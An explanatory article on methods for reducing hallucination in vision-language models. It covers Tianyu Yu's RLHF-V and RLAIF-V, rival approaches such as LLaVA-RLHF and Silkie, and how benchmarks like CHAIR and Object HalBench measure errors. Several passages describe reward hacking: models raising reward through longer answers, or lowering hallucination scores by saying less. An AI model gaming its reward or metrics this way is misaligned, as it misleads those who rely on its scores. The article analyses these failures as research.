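# Tianyu Yu's RLHF-V and RLAIF-V and other preference methods against hallucination in vision-language models

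## What visual hallucination is and how it is measured

A vision-language model is a language model that takes both images and text as input. When people ask such models to describe photographs or answer questions about them, the answers often mix true and false statements. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) gives an early example, in which a captioning system called Neural Baby Talk described a photograph as "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench". The photograph shows a woman on the phone, but no bench. Researchers use the term hallucination for text that the image does not support. A hallucination can concern any visible detail, such as whether an object is present, its colour, its position or what a person is doing with it.

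Between 2023 and 2025, several groups tried to reduce hallucination by training models on pairs of answers, one better and one worse, but they disagreed about what kind of feedback to use. Tianyu Yu's group at Tsinghua University had people correct the wrong segments of an answer (RLHF-V) and later had open models check an answer's claims one by one (RLAIF-V). Others judged whole answers (LLaVA-RLHF, Silkie) or built the good and bad answers artificially (HA-DPO, POVID).

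Most of these models combine a vision encoder, which turns the image into numbers, with a language model and a small network that connects the two. Developers first train the encoder and the language model separately, then align them on captioned images, and finally fine-tune the whole model on sample questions and answers about pictures. The finished model has learned strong associations between things that occur together, and many hallucinations follow them. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, studied four models on COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs with labelled objects. About half of the hallucinated objects were among the ten most common in COCO. When the picture contained a dining table, about 60% of them were among the ten that most often appear with dining tables.

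The training text is another source of error. In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) point out that a text-only version of GPT-4 wrote the sample answers used to train LLaVA, a widely used open model. It worked from captions and object labels, without the images, and some of its answers do not match them.

### Training on preferences

Fine-tuning on sample answers gives a model only text to imitate. Preference training also shows it what to avoid. It uses preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same image and prompt, with one labeled preferred and the other rejected. The labels can come from a person, another model or a rule.

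Sun and colleagues used such pairs in an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They trained a second network, called a reward model, to give each answer a numerical score based on the image and prompt, with preferred answers scoring higher than rejected ones. They then trained the vision-language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behavior.

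A reward model only approximates human judgement, so training can raise the reward without improving the answers, a problem called reward hacking. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, a model trained with ordinary RLHF earned more reward by writing longer answers. Its score on LLaVA-Bench, a GPT-4-graded test of general helpfulness, rose from 86.3 to 93.4, but its score on the group's own hallucination test stayed at 1.8.

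Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023, does without the separate reward model and trains on the pairs directly. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, give its loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. In shortened notation it is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_w) - s(y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad s(y) = \log \pi(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$$

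Here $x$ is the image with its prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. $\pi(y|x)$ is the probability of an answer under the model in training, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ is its probability under the base model, a frozen copy made before preference training. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the constant $\beta$ controls how far the model can move from the base model. The score $s(y)$ measures how much training has raised or lowered the probability of an answer, and the loss falls as the preferred answer's score rises relative to the rejected answer's.

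At the start the two models are identical, so both scores are 0 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss drops to 0.41 with $\beta$ at 0.5, the value in RLHF-V.

The formula still contains a reward, in disguise. For any reward function, the best model under the drift penalty satisfies

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,[\,s_*(y) + \log Z(x)\,]$$

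where $s_*(y)$ is the score of the answer under that best model. $Z(x)$ depends only on the image and prompt, so it cancels when one compares two answers to the same prompt. What remains is the difference inside the loss. Truth appears nowhere in it. The model learns whatever separates preferred answers from rejected ones, which may be accuracy but may also be wording or length, and so a great deal depends on how the pairs come about.

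### Counting false objects

The oldest measure of hallucination is CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced in the paper with the missing bench. It has two forms:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}} \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{sentences with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all sentences}}$$

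The bench caption mentions a person, a phone and a bench, so its CHAIR<sub>i</sub> is 0.33 and its CHAIR<sub>s</sub> is 1. A program finds the objects by making every word singular and mapping synonyms to the 80 object types in COCO ("player" becomes "person"). An object counts as present if either COCO's labels or the human-written captions for the image include it. The captions are necessary because COCO's only label for tables is "dining table", while people also write "table" for coffee tables and side tables.

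Researchers still use CHAIR, but not all in the same way. Captions were one sentence long in 2018, whereas current models write paragraphs. *Learning to Instruct for Visual Instruction Tuning* (2025) defines CHAIR<sub>s</sub> over sentences, while *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) defines it over whole captions. A six-sentence description with one false object would score 1/6 under the first definition and 1 under the second. Images, prompts and length limits also vary, so CHAIR figures from different papers are hard to compare.

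Object HalBench is the benchmark derived from CHAIR that matters most for Yu's work. In Yu and colleagues' version, the model describes 300 random images from COCO's validation set, using eight differently worded prompts to make the result more stable. ChatGPT then extracts the objects from each description, which the group found more accurate than matching words against a list. The response hallucination rate is the share of descriptions with at least one false object, counting only descriptions that mention a COCO object. The mention hallucination rate is the share of all COCO object mentions that are false.

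CHAIR and Object HalBench cover only COCO's 80 object types, so they don't penalize a model for inventing a lamp, which COCO has no label for. They also don't count errors about things other than objects, which are common. When people corrected answers for RLHF-V, objects made up 41.2% of the corrected segments, positions 20.3% and numbers 16.5%.

### Why shorter answers score better

If ten captions mention five objects each, and four of the captions contain one false object, the response rate is 4 in 10, or 40%, and the mention rate is 4 in 50, or 8%. If every mention instead has an independent 8% chance of being wrong, a five-object caption contains an error 34% of the time (1 − 0.92<sup>5</sup>). This is a little below 40% because some captions contain more than one error. A two-object caption contains an error only 15% of the time. A model that writes two-object captions would therefore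 have a lower response rate than one that writes five-object captions, even if both identify objects equally accurately.

Li and colleagues measured the size of the effect by giving five models two prompts with nearly the same meaning, "Generate a short caption of the image" and "Provide a brief description of the given image". The table shows the changes from the first prompt to the second.

| Model | Average words | CHAIR<sub>i</sub> (%) | CHAIR<sub>s</sub> (%) |
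|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 64.3 → 90.7 | 10.5 → 18.8 | 32.7 → 62.7 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 35.8 → 98.5 | 14.8 → 30.2 | 25.4 → 76.8 |
| MultiModal-GPT | 11.6 → 45.7 | 11.1 → 18.2 | 15.0 → 36.2 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 24.7 → 116.2 | 6.7 → 9.2 | 9.5 → 31.5 |
| InstructBLIP | 8.5 → 7.5 | 2.6 → 2.5 | 3.7 → 3.4 |

InstructBLIP is the only model whose captions did not get longer, and the only one whose hallucination rates did not rise. For the other four, the share of mentions that were false also went up, so the extra errors did not come only from making more mentions. The ranking of the models also depends on the prompt. LLaVA does slightly better than MultiModal-GPT on CHAIR<sub>i</sub> with the first prompt and slightly worse with the second.

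Length also complicates comparisons between trained models. On Object HalBench, RLHF-V had a slightly lower response rate than GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision model of 2023 (12.2% against 13.6%). But GPT-4V's answers mentioned about 2.1 times as many objects, and the mention rates were almost equal, at 7.5% for RLHF-V and 7.3% for GPT-4V. Yu and colleagues also tried fine-tuning their model on 1,200 of GPT-4V's long descriptions. It then mentioned many more objects, and the share of its answers that people marked as containing a false object rose from 21.9% to 45.2%. They attribute this to the model learning to supply a level of detail that it could not perceive.

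One safeguard is to report recall as well, which is the share of objects in the image that the caption mentions. Recall will fall if a model improves its CHAIR score by leaving objects out. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) reports both measures.

The reward implicit in DPO can favour short answers. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF-V*, used that reward to pick the best of 64 sampled answers from LLaVA 1.5, and the picks were on average 7.7 words shorter than ordinary samples. After the group divided the reward by answer length, the picks were 3.9 words longer.

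### Yes/no questions

Li and colleagues proposed avoiding the problem with length by using yes-or-no questions instead of descriptions. Their benchmark, POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), consists of questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?". Half of them concern objects that are in the image. The absent objects are chosen in one of three ways: at random, from the most frequent objects in the dataset, or from the objects that most often appear together with those in the image. The third method, called adversarial, targets the dining-table kind of mistake. *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) describes a common version with 500 images from each of three datasets and six questions per image for each method, or 27,000 questions in all.

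Scoring POPE needs no parsing and no judge, but the summary figures can mislead. Early models answered yes to nearly every question. LLaVA did so for 95% of the questions in the random version and was right on 54%, barely better than chance. Papers often report F1, which combines precision (how many of the yes answers are correct) with recall (how many of the objects present get a yes). A model can get a seemingly respectable F1 of 66.7 on POPE by always answering yes. The benchmark is still in use. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) runs it alongside a similar test on another photo collection, where three in four questions concern absent objects, so a model that always answers no would be right 75% of the time.

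AMBER is a larger benchmark, with more than 15,000 samples. Yu's group uses its yes/no part and reports accuracy and F1.

The main fault of these tests is that they may be a poor guide to what a model writes freely, since a model may well correctly deny that an object is present when asked and still include it in a caption. Sun and colleagues found that yes/no results sometimes disagreed with the same model's detailed descriptions, and Yu's group left such tests out of the RLHF-V paper for a similar reason. In the RLAIF-V paper's comparison, POVID put a false object into 48.1% of its descriptions on Object HalBench and answered 82.9% of AMBER's questions correctly. For RLHF-V the figures were 12.2% and 72.6%. The two kinds of benchmark would therefore rank the systems in opposite order, although this doesn't test their training methods because the systems also differ in size and base model.

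### Judging free answers

The remaining measures let the model answer freely and have a person or another model look for errors. Sun and colleagues built MMHal-Bench from 96 images with one question each, covering eight types of question for each of twelve object topics. Some questions ask for a count or a comparison. Others ask about something that is not in the image, and a good answer points this out. The group kept only questions on which the original 13-billion-parameter LLaVA hallucinated, so that model's score is artificially low.

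GPT-4 grades the answers without the image, using the question, the names of objects in the picture and a reference answer written by a person. It therefore cannot check a true detail that is missing from both the object list and the reference answer. Sun and colleagues reported that GPT-4 agreed with people 94% of the time on whether answers from two models contained a hallucination. They also conceded that short or evasive answers can score well.

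In 2023, Yu's group found the annotations too incomplete for GPT-4 to detect hallucinations reliably, so it used human graders for that part. In 2024 it went back to GPT-4 as the grader, so the human and GPT-4 results can be roughly compared. For RLHF-V, people found hallucinations in 52.1% of answers and GPT-4 in 51.0%. For Qwen-VL-Chat, an open model from Alibaba, people found them in 52.1% and GPT-4 in 38.5%. The two papers may not have graded the same answers. Still, a gap of about one point for one model and almost fourteen for the other suggests that GPT-4's errors vary by model, which distorts comparisons more than uniform leniency would.

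MHumanEval, from the RLHF-V paper, has 146 samples, 50 from Object HalBench and all 96 from MMHal-Bench. Human annotators do all the scoring, marking each hallucinated segment and its type. Of all these measures, it comes closest to counting what a reader would call an error. With only 146 answers, a rate near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about eight points either way (about ten on the 96 of MMHal-Bench), so differences of a few points between models mean little. Because the questions overlap, good results on MHumanEval and MMHal-Bench are not fully independent.

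*Beyond Hallucinations* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced HA-DPO, uses a sentence-level hallucination ratio, which is the share of sentences that contain a hallucination. The test covers descriptions of 200 images from Visual Genome, a dataset in which people have described many separate regions of each picture. GPT-4 checks each sentence against those region descriptions, and any kind of error counts. Zhao, Wang and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 is about 95% accurate at this task. Dividing by the number of sentences partly corrects for the length of a description, though a model could still lower its ratio by padding an answer with safe remarks.

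RefoMB, a benchmark from the RLAIF-V paper, tries to compensate for the grader's inability to see images by giving it much better text descriptions. It has 120 images with three instructions each, and the 360 instructions range from reading text in the image to creative writing. The image descriptions average 706 words. GPT-4V drafted them, people corrected and extended them, and at least two graduate students checked each one. GPT-4 then compares the model's answer with GPT-4V's answer to the same instruction. The trustworthiness win rate reflects which answer has fewer hallucinations, and the overall win rate reflects which is more helpful. GPT-4V scores 50% on both by definition.

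The two rates can differ widely. On the 99 instructions of the development set, the best RLAIF-V system had a trustworthiness win rate of 62.9% but an overall win rate of 30.3%. It made fewer errors than GPT-4V, but the grader usually found its answers less useful. The comparison may also favour GPT-4V, since any mistake in its drafts that the human editors missed became part of the reference.

To compare the graders, Yu and colleagues sampled 100 verdicts from each benchmark and had people check them. People agreed with 85 of the verdicts for MMHal-Bench and 96 for RefoMB. Part of the difference may come from ties, since there were 34 for MMHal-Bench and nine for RefoMB. The 85 measures agreement about which of two answers is better, while Sun's 94% measures agreement about whether an answer contains a hallucination, so the 85 doesn't correct Sun's figure. Each group reports a figure in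 the mid-nineties for its own benchmark, and the only low figure comes from a group with a competing benchmark.

### Visual errors in late 2026

GPT-4V is a 2023 model, so outscoring it is now only of historical interest. Three benchmarks from November 2026 better show how current models perform. They test perception through questions and puzzles and do not measure hallucination rates per response or per object mention, so their scores cannot be compared directly with those from Object HalBench.

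*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, some in text alone and some with images. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed on every repeated try and every close variant of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers across the benchmark, and extra reasoning time helped far less with visual perception than with text. The researchers chose seed questions that at least one recent model had failed, so the 73% reflects known weak spots rather than everyday use.

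In *TuringSpace* (2026), models solve interactive visual puzzles by clicking and dragging on a screen. Misreading the screenshot caused 57.1% of the failures, most often because the model misjudged depth. The models also misread the results of their own actions, so looking at the screen again often did not correct their mistakes. Better models make fewer of these errors. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra failed 97 of 375 attempts and Google's Gemini 4 Argon failed 153, and perception errors accounted for 39 of the 56 extra failures.

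Counting errors were among the types Yu's annotators corrected in 2023, and counting is still hard for vision-language models. *HumanSightBench* (2026) divides visual perception into 21 abilities, and every model tested failed on 61.8% of the counting items.

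## Yu's case for correcting segments and checking claims

When Yu's group published RLHF-V in December 2023, the usual way to collect preferences was to show people two answers and ask which was better. Yu and colleagues argue that this is a poor way to teach accuracy when answers are long. They write the difference between a preferred and a rejected answer as a sum:

$$Y = Y_p + Y_s + Y_n$$

$Y_p$ is the behaviour that people prefer, such as describing the image correctly. $Y_s$ is shallow bias, meaning features that happen to go with the preferred answers but aren't why people preferred them, such as frequent use of certain words. $Y_n$ is noise from the many ways of wording the same thing. The group uses the sum only to sort what a model might learn from a pair, and doesn't calculate the quantities. Learning $Y_s$ results in reward hacking. $Y_n$ makes $Y_p$ harder to find, so the model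 needs more examples, but it doesn't push the model in a wrong direction.

A ranking doesn't separate any of this, and it is also hard to produce. If one description gets the number of people right and the colour of a car wrong, and another does the reverse, annotators may well disagree about which is better, and the label will reward a mistake either way.

In RLHF-V, annotators correct the answer instead, so they no longer have to weigh one error against another. If the answer mentions three people and the image shows two, the annotator changes "three" to "two" and leaves the rest alone. The corrected answer becomes the preferred one and the original the rejected one. The two differ only where the original was wrong, so most of the noise and shallow bias should disappear, and the pair also contains the right text.

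The argument is plausible, but corrections have limits. An annotator who only fixes errors does not add what the answer left out, so the pairs train the model to be accurate but not complete. The model could also learn to be vague if annotators often replace specific false details with vaguer ones.

According to the paper's statement of contributions, Yu devised the training algorithm, implemented the training and designed the data collection with co-author Yuan Yao. Yu, who was a master's student at Tsinghua at the time, says the project ran from July to December 2023.

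### Training on corrections

The group took 1,400 prompts from an existing set of sample questions and from image-description requests that GPT-4 had written. Muffin, a 13-billion-parameter model Yu had helped build earlier that year, answered them, and people corrected the answers. The corrected answers averaged 64.4 words and 2.65 corrected segments. Most of the corrections concerned objects, positions and numbers, while 10.0% of the segments concerned attributes such as colour and 5.3% concerned actions.

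Plain DPO makes no use of the fact that someone has marked the errors. It adds up the log probabilities of all the tokens (words or pieces of words) in an answer, and each token counts the same. Yu's variant, dense DPO (DDPO), gives more weight to the segments that the annotator changed. It replaces the log probability of an answer with

$$\log \pi(y|x) = \frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{i \in \text{unchanged}} \log p_i \;+\; \gamma \sum_{i \in \text{corrected}} \log p_i\Big], \qquad N = n_u + \gamma\, n_c$$

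Here $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$ given the image, the prompt and the tokens before it, and $n_u$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of unchanged and corrected tokens. In the rejected answer, the "corrected" tokens are the wrong ones that the annotator replaced. The weight $\gamma$ is 5 in RLHF-V. Dividing by $N$ turns the sum into a weighted average, so the score does not grow with the length of the answer. The rest of the DPO loss stays the same.

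If an answer has 60 unchanged tokens and 4 corrected ones, equal weights make the corrected tokens 4/64 of the score, or about 6%. With a weight of 5, the corrected tokens count as 20, so $N$ is 80 and their share rises to 25%.

RLHF-V also includes two changes that don't involve preferences. Before the preference training, the group fine-tuned Muffin on VQAv2, a dataset of questions about photographs with short answers written by people. These answers are more reliable than the machine-written text used to train many vision-language models. The group also stopped randomly cropping images during training, a common way to add variety to the data. Cropping can remove an object that the accompanying text mentions, which teaches the model to describe something that isn't in the image.

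The preference training itself takes only one hour on eight A100 GPUs, according to the project's code page, *Towards Trustworthy MLLMs via Behavior Alignment from Fine-grained Correctional Human Feedback* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023).

### How much the corrections contributed

On Object HalBench, the response hallucination rate fell from 50.5% for Muffin to 12.2% for RLHF-V. On MHumanEval, the share of answers with a false object fell from 33.6% to 21.9%. Yu and colleagues report this 34.8% relative reduction in their abstract, but describe it only as a reduction in the hallucination rate. The share of answers with any type of hallucination fell from 74.7% to 55.5%, a relative reduction of about 26%. GPT-4V had a lower rate, 45.9%.

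The abstract also reports that RLHF-V was more robust than GPT-4V against over-generalization, in which a model adds objects that usually belong in a scene, as in the dining-table example.

The group tested the parts of its recipe separately. The table shows the number and share of MHumanEval answers with any kind of hallucination.

| Model | Rate | Answers out of 146 |
|---|---|---|
| Muffin | 74.7% | 109 |
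| Muffin tuned on VQAv2 only | 65.1% | 95 |
| Full recipe with plain DPO | 57.5% | 84 |
| Full recipe with DDPO (RLHF-V) | 55.5% | 81 |
| GPT-4V | 45.9% | 67 |

Tuning on VQAv2 alone removed hallucinations from 14 answers, and the rest of the recipe removed them from another 14, so half of the total gain came without any preference data. The headline comparison uses the original Muffin as its baseline, which makes the whole gain appear to come from the 1,400 corrections.

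DDPO beat plain DPO by three answers out of 146, which is well within the margin of error. Even this small difference may not come from the extra weight, because the formulas, as written, also average token scores in DDPO but sum them in plain DPO. One possible reason for the weak effect is that much of the unchanged text already has no effect on plain DPO's loss. A token's probability depends only on what precedes it, so every token before the first correction has the same probability in both answers and cancels when the loss subtracts one score from the other, leaving only the correction and the text after it. The results support training on corrected answers more than they support Yu's algorithm for doing so.

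### From people to open models

Hallucinations kept falling as the group trained on more of its 1,400 corrections, and the group continued to collect more. According to the project's page, it added 1,065 corrections of LLaVA-13B's answers in December 2023. By January 2024 the set had grown to about 5,700 corrections, covering more models and new kinds of images, such as paintings, landmarks and pictures containing text.

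But people correct the mistakes of particular models, and other models may make different ones. In the RLAIF-V paper, Yu and colleagues found that Muffin and the first LLaVA had written about two thirds of the answers in the enlarged dataset, while LLaVA 1.5 7B, the model they now wanted to improve, had written none. Across the eight question types of MMHal-Bench, LLaVA 1.5's performance had a slightly negative correlation with that of each older model. This suggests that the older models did not share its weaknesses, though with only 12 questions per type the correlations are very uncertain. Each new model would need its own corrections, and human correction is slow and expensive.

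Other groups had used GPT-4V for feedback. Yu and colleagues object that this is also expensive, and that it mostly passes on a stronger model's abilities, so it stops helping once the model in training is as good as its teacher. RLAIF-V, which they first released in May 2024 and presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2025, uses only open models. Yu reports having proposed the framework.

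The model in training first writes several answers to the same image and prompt. Only the random seed changes, so the answers should be similar in style. The group calls this "deconfounded" sampling. It is meant to remove what RLHF-V calls shallow bias, since both answers in a pair come from the same model. It does not remove the noise, because two freely written answers can differ in almost every sentence.

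A small language model then splits each answer into factual claims and leaves out opinions. It turns every claim into a yes/no question, so "The clock reads around 11:20" becomes "Does the clock read around 11:20?" For these two tasks, the group fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, on examples from the 70-billion-parameter version.

The labeler model looks at the image and answers each question. If it gives "no" a higher probability than "yes", the claim counts as rejected. A narrow "no" counts as much as a confident one. The score of an answer is minus the number of its rejected claims:

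$$S(y) = -\,n_{\text{rej}}$$

Any two answers to the same prompt can form a preference pair if their scores differ, with the higher-scoring answer preferred. The group keeps at most two randomly chosen pairs per prompt and reports that this lowers performance only slightly. It then trains the model with ordinary DPO.

The improved model writes a new set of answers and the cycle repeats, for four rounds in all with 4,000 prompts each. New answers are needed because the model changes as it learns, so its old answers become a poor guide to its current mistakes. In a test on the 12-billion-parameter version, training without updating the answers soon stopped helping, while training with updates kept improving results on Object HalBench and RefoMB.

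For a 7-billion-parameter model, data collection took 48 hours and training took six, both on a machine with eight A100 GPUs. This is far more computing than RLHF-V needed, but no one has to annotate anything.

RLAIF-V uses the claims only to decide which answer wins. Its loss compares two whole answers and has no information about which sentences were wrong. If an answer with one false claim beats an answer with three, training favours everything in the winner, including its false claim. In RLHF-V, the preferred answer has no known errors, and the loss gives extra weight to the places where the two answers differ. RLAIF-V gives up much of what the earlier paper argued for and relies instead on many pairs and more accurate labels.

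### Counting wrong claims

The scoring rule doesn't adjust for the number of claims an answer makes. Suppose one answer makes ten claims, two of them wrong, and another makes four, one of them wrong. The shorter answer scores better because it has fewer errors, even though the longer one has a lower error rate (20% against 25%) and more correct claims (eight against three).

Counting errors therefore favours answers that make fewer claims, as response hallucination rates also do. A model trained on preference pairs chosen this way could reduce its errors just by writing less.

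To counter this, the group filters the pairs to keep the difference in length between preferred and rejected answers below one word. This removes the most obvious shortcut, but it doesn't control the number of claims, so an answer of the same length made up of opinions or general remarks would still have an advantage.

Yu and colleagues compared the two rules directly:

| Measure | Counting | Percentage |
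|---|---|---|
| Human agreement with the pairs | 96.7% | 83.3% |
| Object HalBench, response rate | 13.3% | 27.1% |
| Object HalBench, mention rate | 7.5% | 13.9% |
| MHumanEval, all types | 41.8% | 53.4% |
| AMBER, accuracy | 79.9% | 78.1% |

Counting scores better on every measure. The response rates on Object HalBench and MHumanEval favour shorter answers, so they cannot show how much of the advantage comes from better accuracy. The mention rate, which is less sensitive to length, also fell by almost half. On AMBER's yes/no questions, where description length doesn't matter, the gap is less than two points. The agreement figure is the best argument for labelling pairs by counting, although people who look for errors may also be counting them.

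### Results with a stronger labeler and with none

Yu's team tried RLAIF-V in two settings. In one, LLaVA-NeXT, a 34-billion-parameter model, judged the answers of the much smaller LLaVA 1.5 7B. In the other, OmniLMM, a 12-billion-parameter model from the open-source group OpenBMB, judged its own answers. The public release of OmniLMM had already been trained with RLHF-V, so the team started from a version without that training.

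| Model in training | Labeler model | Object HalBench, response rate | MHumanEval, all types |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 54.5% → 10.5% | 67.1% → 44.5% |
| OmniLMM 12B | OmniLMM 12B | 19.4% → 4.5% | 52.7% → 35.6% |

For LLaVA 1.5, Yu and colleagues report these results as an 80.7% reduction in object hallucination and a 33.7% reduction in overall hallucination. RLAIF-V removed most of the false objects that Object HalBench counts, but people checking for all kinds of errors still found them in 65 of 146 answers.

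The paper's title claims "Super GPT-4V Trustworthiness". On MHumanEval, the 7-billion-parameter model gave 65 flawed answers and GPT-4V gave 67, which is effectively a tie. An earlier version of the paper reported a rate of 37.7% for this model, which would have been a clear lead. OmniLMM supports the claim better, with 52 flawed answers, but even its lead over GPT-4V falls just short of statistical significance if the two sets of answers are treated as independent.

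The gains did not make the models less useful, at least as GPT-4 judged it. On the 261 test instructions of RefoMB, the overall win rate against GPT-4V rose from 15.5% to 18.2% for LLaVA 1.5 and from 16.5% to 25.9% for OmniLMM. These rates would probably have fallen if the models had merely learned to say less. Both models still remained far behind GPT-4V by this measure.

The OmniLMM result is the more surprising of the two, because no stronger model judged its outputs. The likely explanation is that yes/no answers are more reliable than free descriptions. A model that adds a chair to its description may still answer no when asked whether there is one. RLAIF-V uses the more reliable yes/no answers to improve the descriptions, so training won't remove the chair if the model also wrongly answers yes.

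The group also used the pairs from OmniLMM's first round to train four other models, including LLaVA 1.5 in two sizes. Hallucination fell in all of them, in some cases by more than in OmniLMM itself. Pairs can evidently help a model that did not generate them, even if fresh answers work better over several rounds.

Yu and colleagues also used the trained models to choose among their own answers. A model writes 16 or 32 answers to a prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest length-adjusted DPO reward. Although this best-of-N selection requires generating up to 32 times as much text, it raised the trustworthiness win rate only modestly on the RefoMB test instructions, from 44.4% to 48.7% for LLaVA 1.5 and from 54.8% to 56.9% for OmniLMM. The overall win rate rose 0.6 points for one model and fell 0.7 for the other.

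Developers have since built both methods into general-purpose models. MiniCPM-V 2.0, a small model for phones and similar devices, used the RLHF-V data in April 2024. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe an 8-billion-parameter successor, MiniCPM-V 4.5, that uses RLAIF-V in the last phase of its training. The model writes several answers, a claim-by-claim check finds which have fewer errors, and DPO trains the model on the resulting pairs, which now cover videos as well as still images.

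## The case for ranking whole answers or constructing the pairs

Yu objects to ranking because one judgement on a long answer does not show which words were wrong. But ranking has the advantage that both answers can come from the model in training. Sun and colleagues, who published LLaVA-RLHF in September 2023, blame part of the hallucination problem on sample answers whose writers do not know what the model can make out in an image. If a sample answer names a small object that the vision encoder blurs, the model learns to name things it cannot see. Comparing the model's own answers avoids this, since people can prefer the one that guesses less. Corrections such as those in RLHF-V may bring back a milder form of the problem, because an annotator who replaces a wrong detail with the right one relies on what a person can see in the image.

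### A reward model that reads captions

Sun and colleagues first improved their base model by adding about 122,000 examples from human-annotated datasets to LLaVA's training conversations. The improved model then wrote pairs of answers for 10,000 conversations, and crowdworkers compared them for about $3,000, or 30 cents per comparison. The workers had to pick the answer with fewer hallucinations, or the more helpful one if the two tied.

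One of the worked examples in the instructions illustrates the difficulty that Yu's group describes. Two descriptions of a crowded street both contain errors, and the label favours the one that mentions a man holding an umbrella, although nobody in the picture is holding one. A reward model trained on such labels rewards the false claim about the umbrella along with everything else in the preferred answer.

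The reward model learns from the comparisons through a loss much like DPO's, except that it produces the scores $r$ directly:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

The group then trained the vision-language model with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a reinforcement learning algorithm that keeps each update small. In each of about 500 steps, the model answered a batch of prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and PPO made high-scoring answers more likely.

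The reward model is the weak point because it starts as a copy of the fine-tuned vision-language model and may miss the same false objects. Sun and colleagues therefore give it extra text about the image, which they call factual augmentation. For COCO photographs, this text is five human-written captions. For questions from A-OKVQA, a dataset that requires outside knowledge, it is three written explanations of the right answer. If an answer mentions a bench and none of the captions does, the reward model can lower the score even if it cannot tell from the image that the bench is missing. The model in training is not given this text, so it cannot copy from it and does not need it later. However, the reward model may also penalize true details that the captions leave out.

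Fixed rules adjust the score further. Where a question has a known answer, a correct reply earns 2 points, and an answer that breaks off unfinished loses 8. A detailed description loses about one point for every 22 tokens, and an ordinary answer loses about one for every 90. Answers to complex reasoning questions instead gain a point for every 358 tokens.

| Model | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench score | MMHal-Bench, answers with a hallucination |
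|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before → after RLHF | 86.3 → 94.1 | 1.76 → 2.05 | 67% → 68% |
| 13B, before → after RLHF | 85.2 → 95.6 | 2.43 → 2.53 | 55% → 57% |

Both scores rose, but the share of answers with a hallucination did not fall. On MMHal-Bench, GPT-4 gives 0 to 2 points to an answer with a hallucination and 3 to 6 to an answer without one, and more informative answers score higher within each range, so the MMHal-Bench gain must have come from more informative answers. On LLaVA-Bench, most of the smaller model's gain came from complex reasoning, the only category in which the reward favoured longer answers.

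Adding human data lowered the hallucination rate before any preference training, from 76% to 67% for the smaller model and from 84% to 55% for the larger one, although the benchmark's choice of questions exaggerates the larger model's improvement. Half of RLHF-V's gain came from a similar step.

Factual augmentation improved on ordinary RLHF, which had left the smaller model's MMHal-Bench score at 1.8. But the paper does not test the captions and the fixed rules separately, so either could explain the improvement. Its abstract reports a 60% improvement over other baselines on MMHal-Bench. Preference training contributed 16% for the smaller model and 4% for the larger one.

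### GPT-4V as a judge of many tasks

A model that learns only to avoid false objects may get worse at other things. Li, Xie and colleagues (2023), a different group from the one behind POPE, aimed mainly for breadth in *Silkie*. They gathered 80,258 instructions from nine datasets, which include medical images, pages of text and questions with misleading premises. For each instruction, four models drawn at random from a pool of 12 each wrote an answer. The pool included GPT-4V and two versions of LLaVA-RLHF.

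Given the image, GPT-4V then scored each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, visual faithfulness and ethics. The average of the three scores ranks the answers, and any two answers with different averages form a preference pair, so one instruction yields up to six pairs. The group used the pairs to train Qwen-VL-Chat with DPO and called the result Silkie.

Because the scores are averaged, an answer's faithfulness to the image only partly determines its rank. Most answers scored close to 5 for ethics, so helpfulness and faithfulness usually decide the ranking. With equal ethics scores, an answer rated 5 for helpfulness and 3 for faithfulness ranks above one rated 3 for helpfulness and 4 for faithfulness. The group also found that helpfulness and faithfulness scores had very similar distributions, and it suspects that an answer's apparent helpfulness influenced the faithfulness score GPT-4V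 gave it.

Silkie improved on all four tests in the 2023 paper. Its score on MMHal-Bench, a hallucination test of 96 questions, rose from 2.89 to 3.02. That gain is small for so few questions, but shorter answers do not explain it, because the average answer grew from 22.3 to 27.3 words. On MME, a broad test of yes/no questions, perception rose from 1440.5 to 1539.6 and cognition, which includes arithmetic and code, from 362.5 to 397.1. MM-Vet, which tests combinations of skills, rose from 45.7 to 49.9.

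Two controls make it more likely that Silkie improved because of GPT-4V's judgements, and not just by learning to write longer answers or sound like GPT-4V. When the researchers always preferred the longest answer, the MMHal-Bench score fell to 2.59. When they always preferred GPT-4V's own answer, it was 2.81. Neither score beat that of the base model without preference training.

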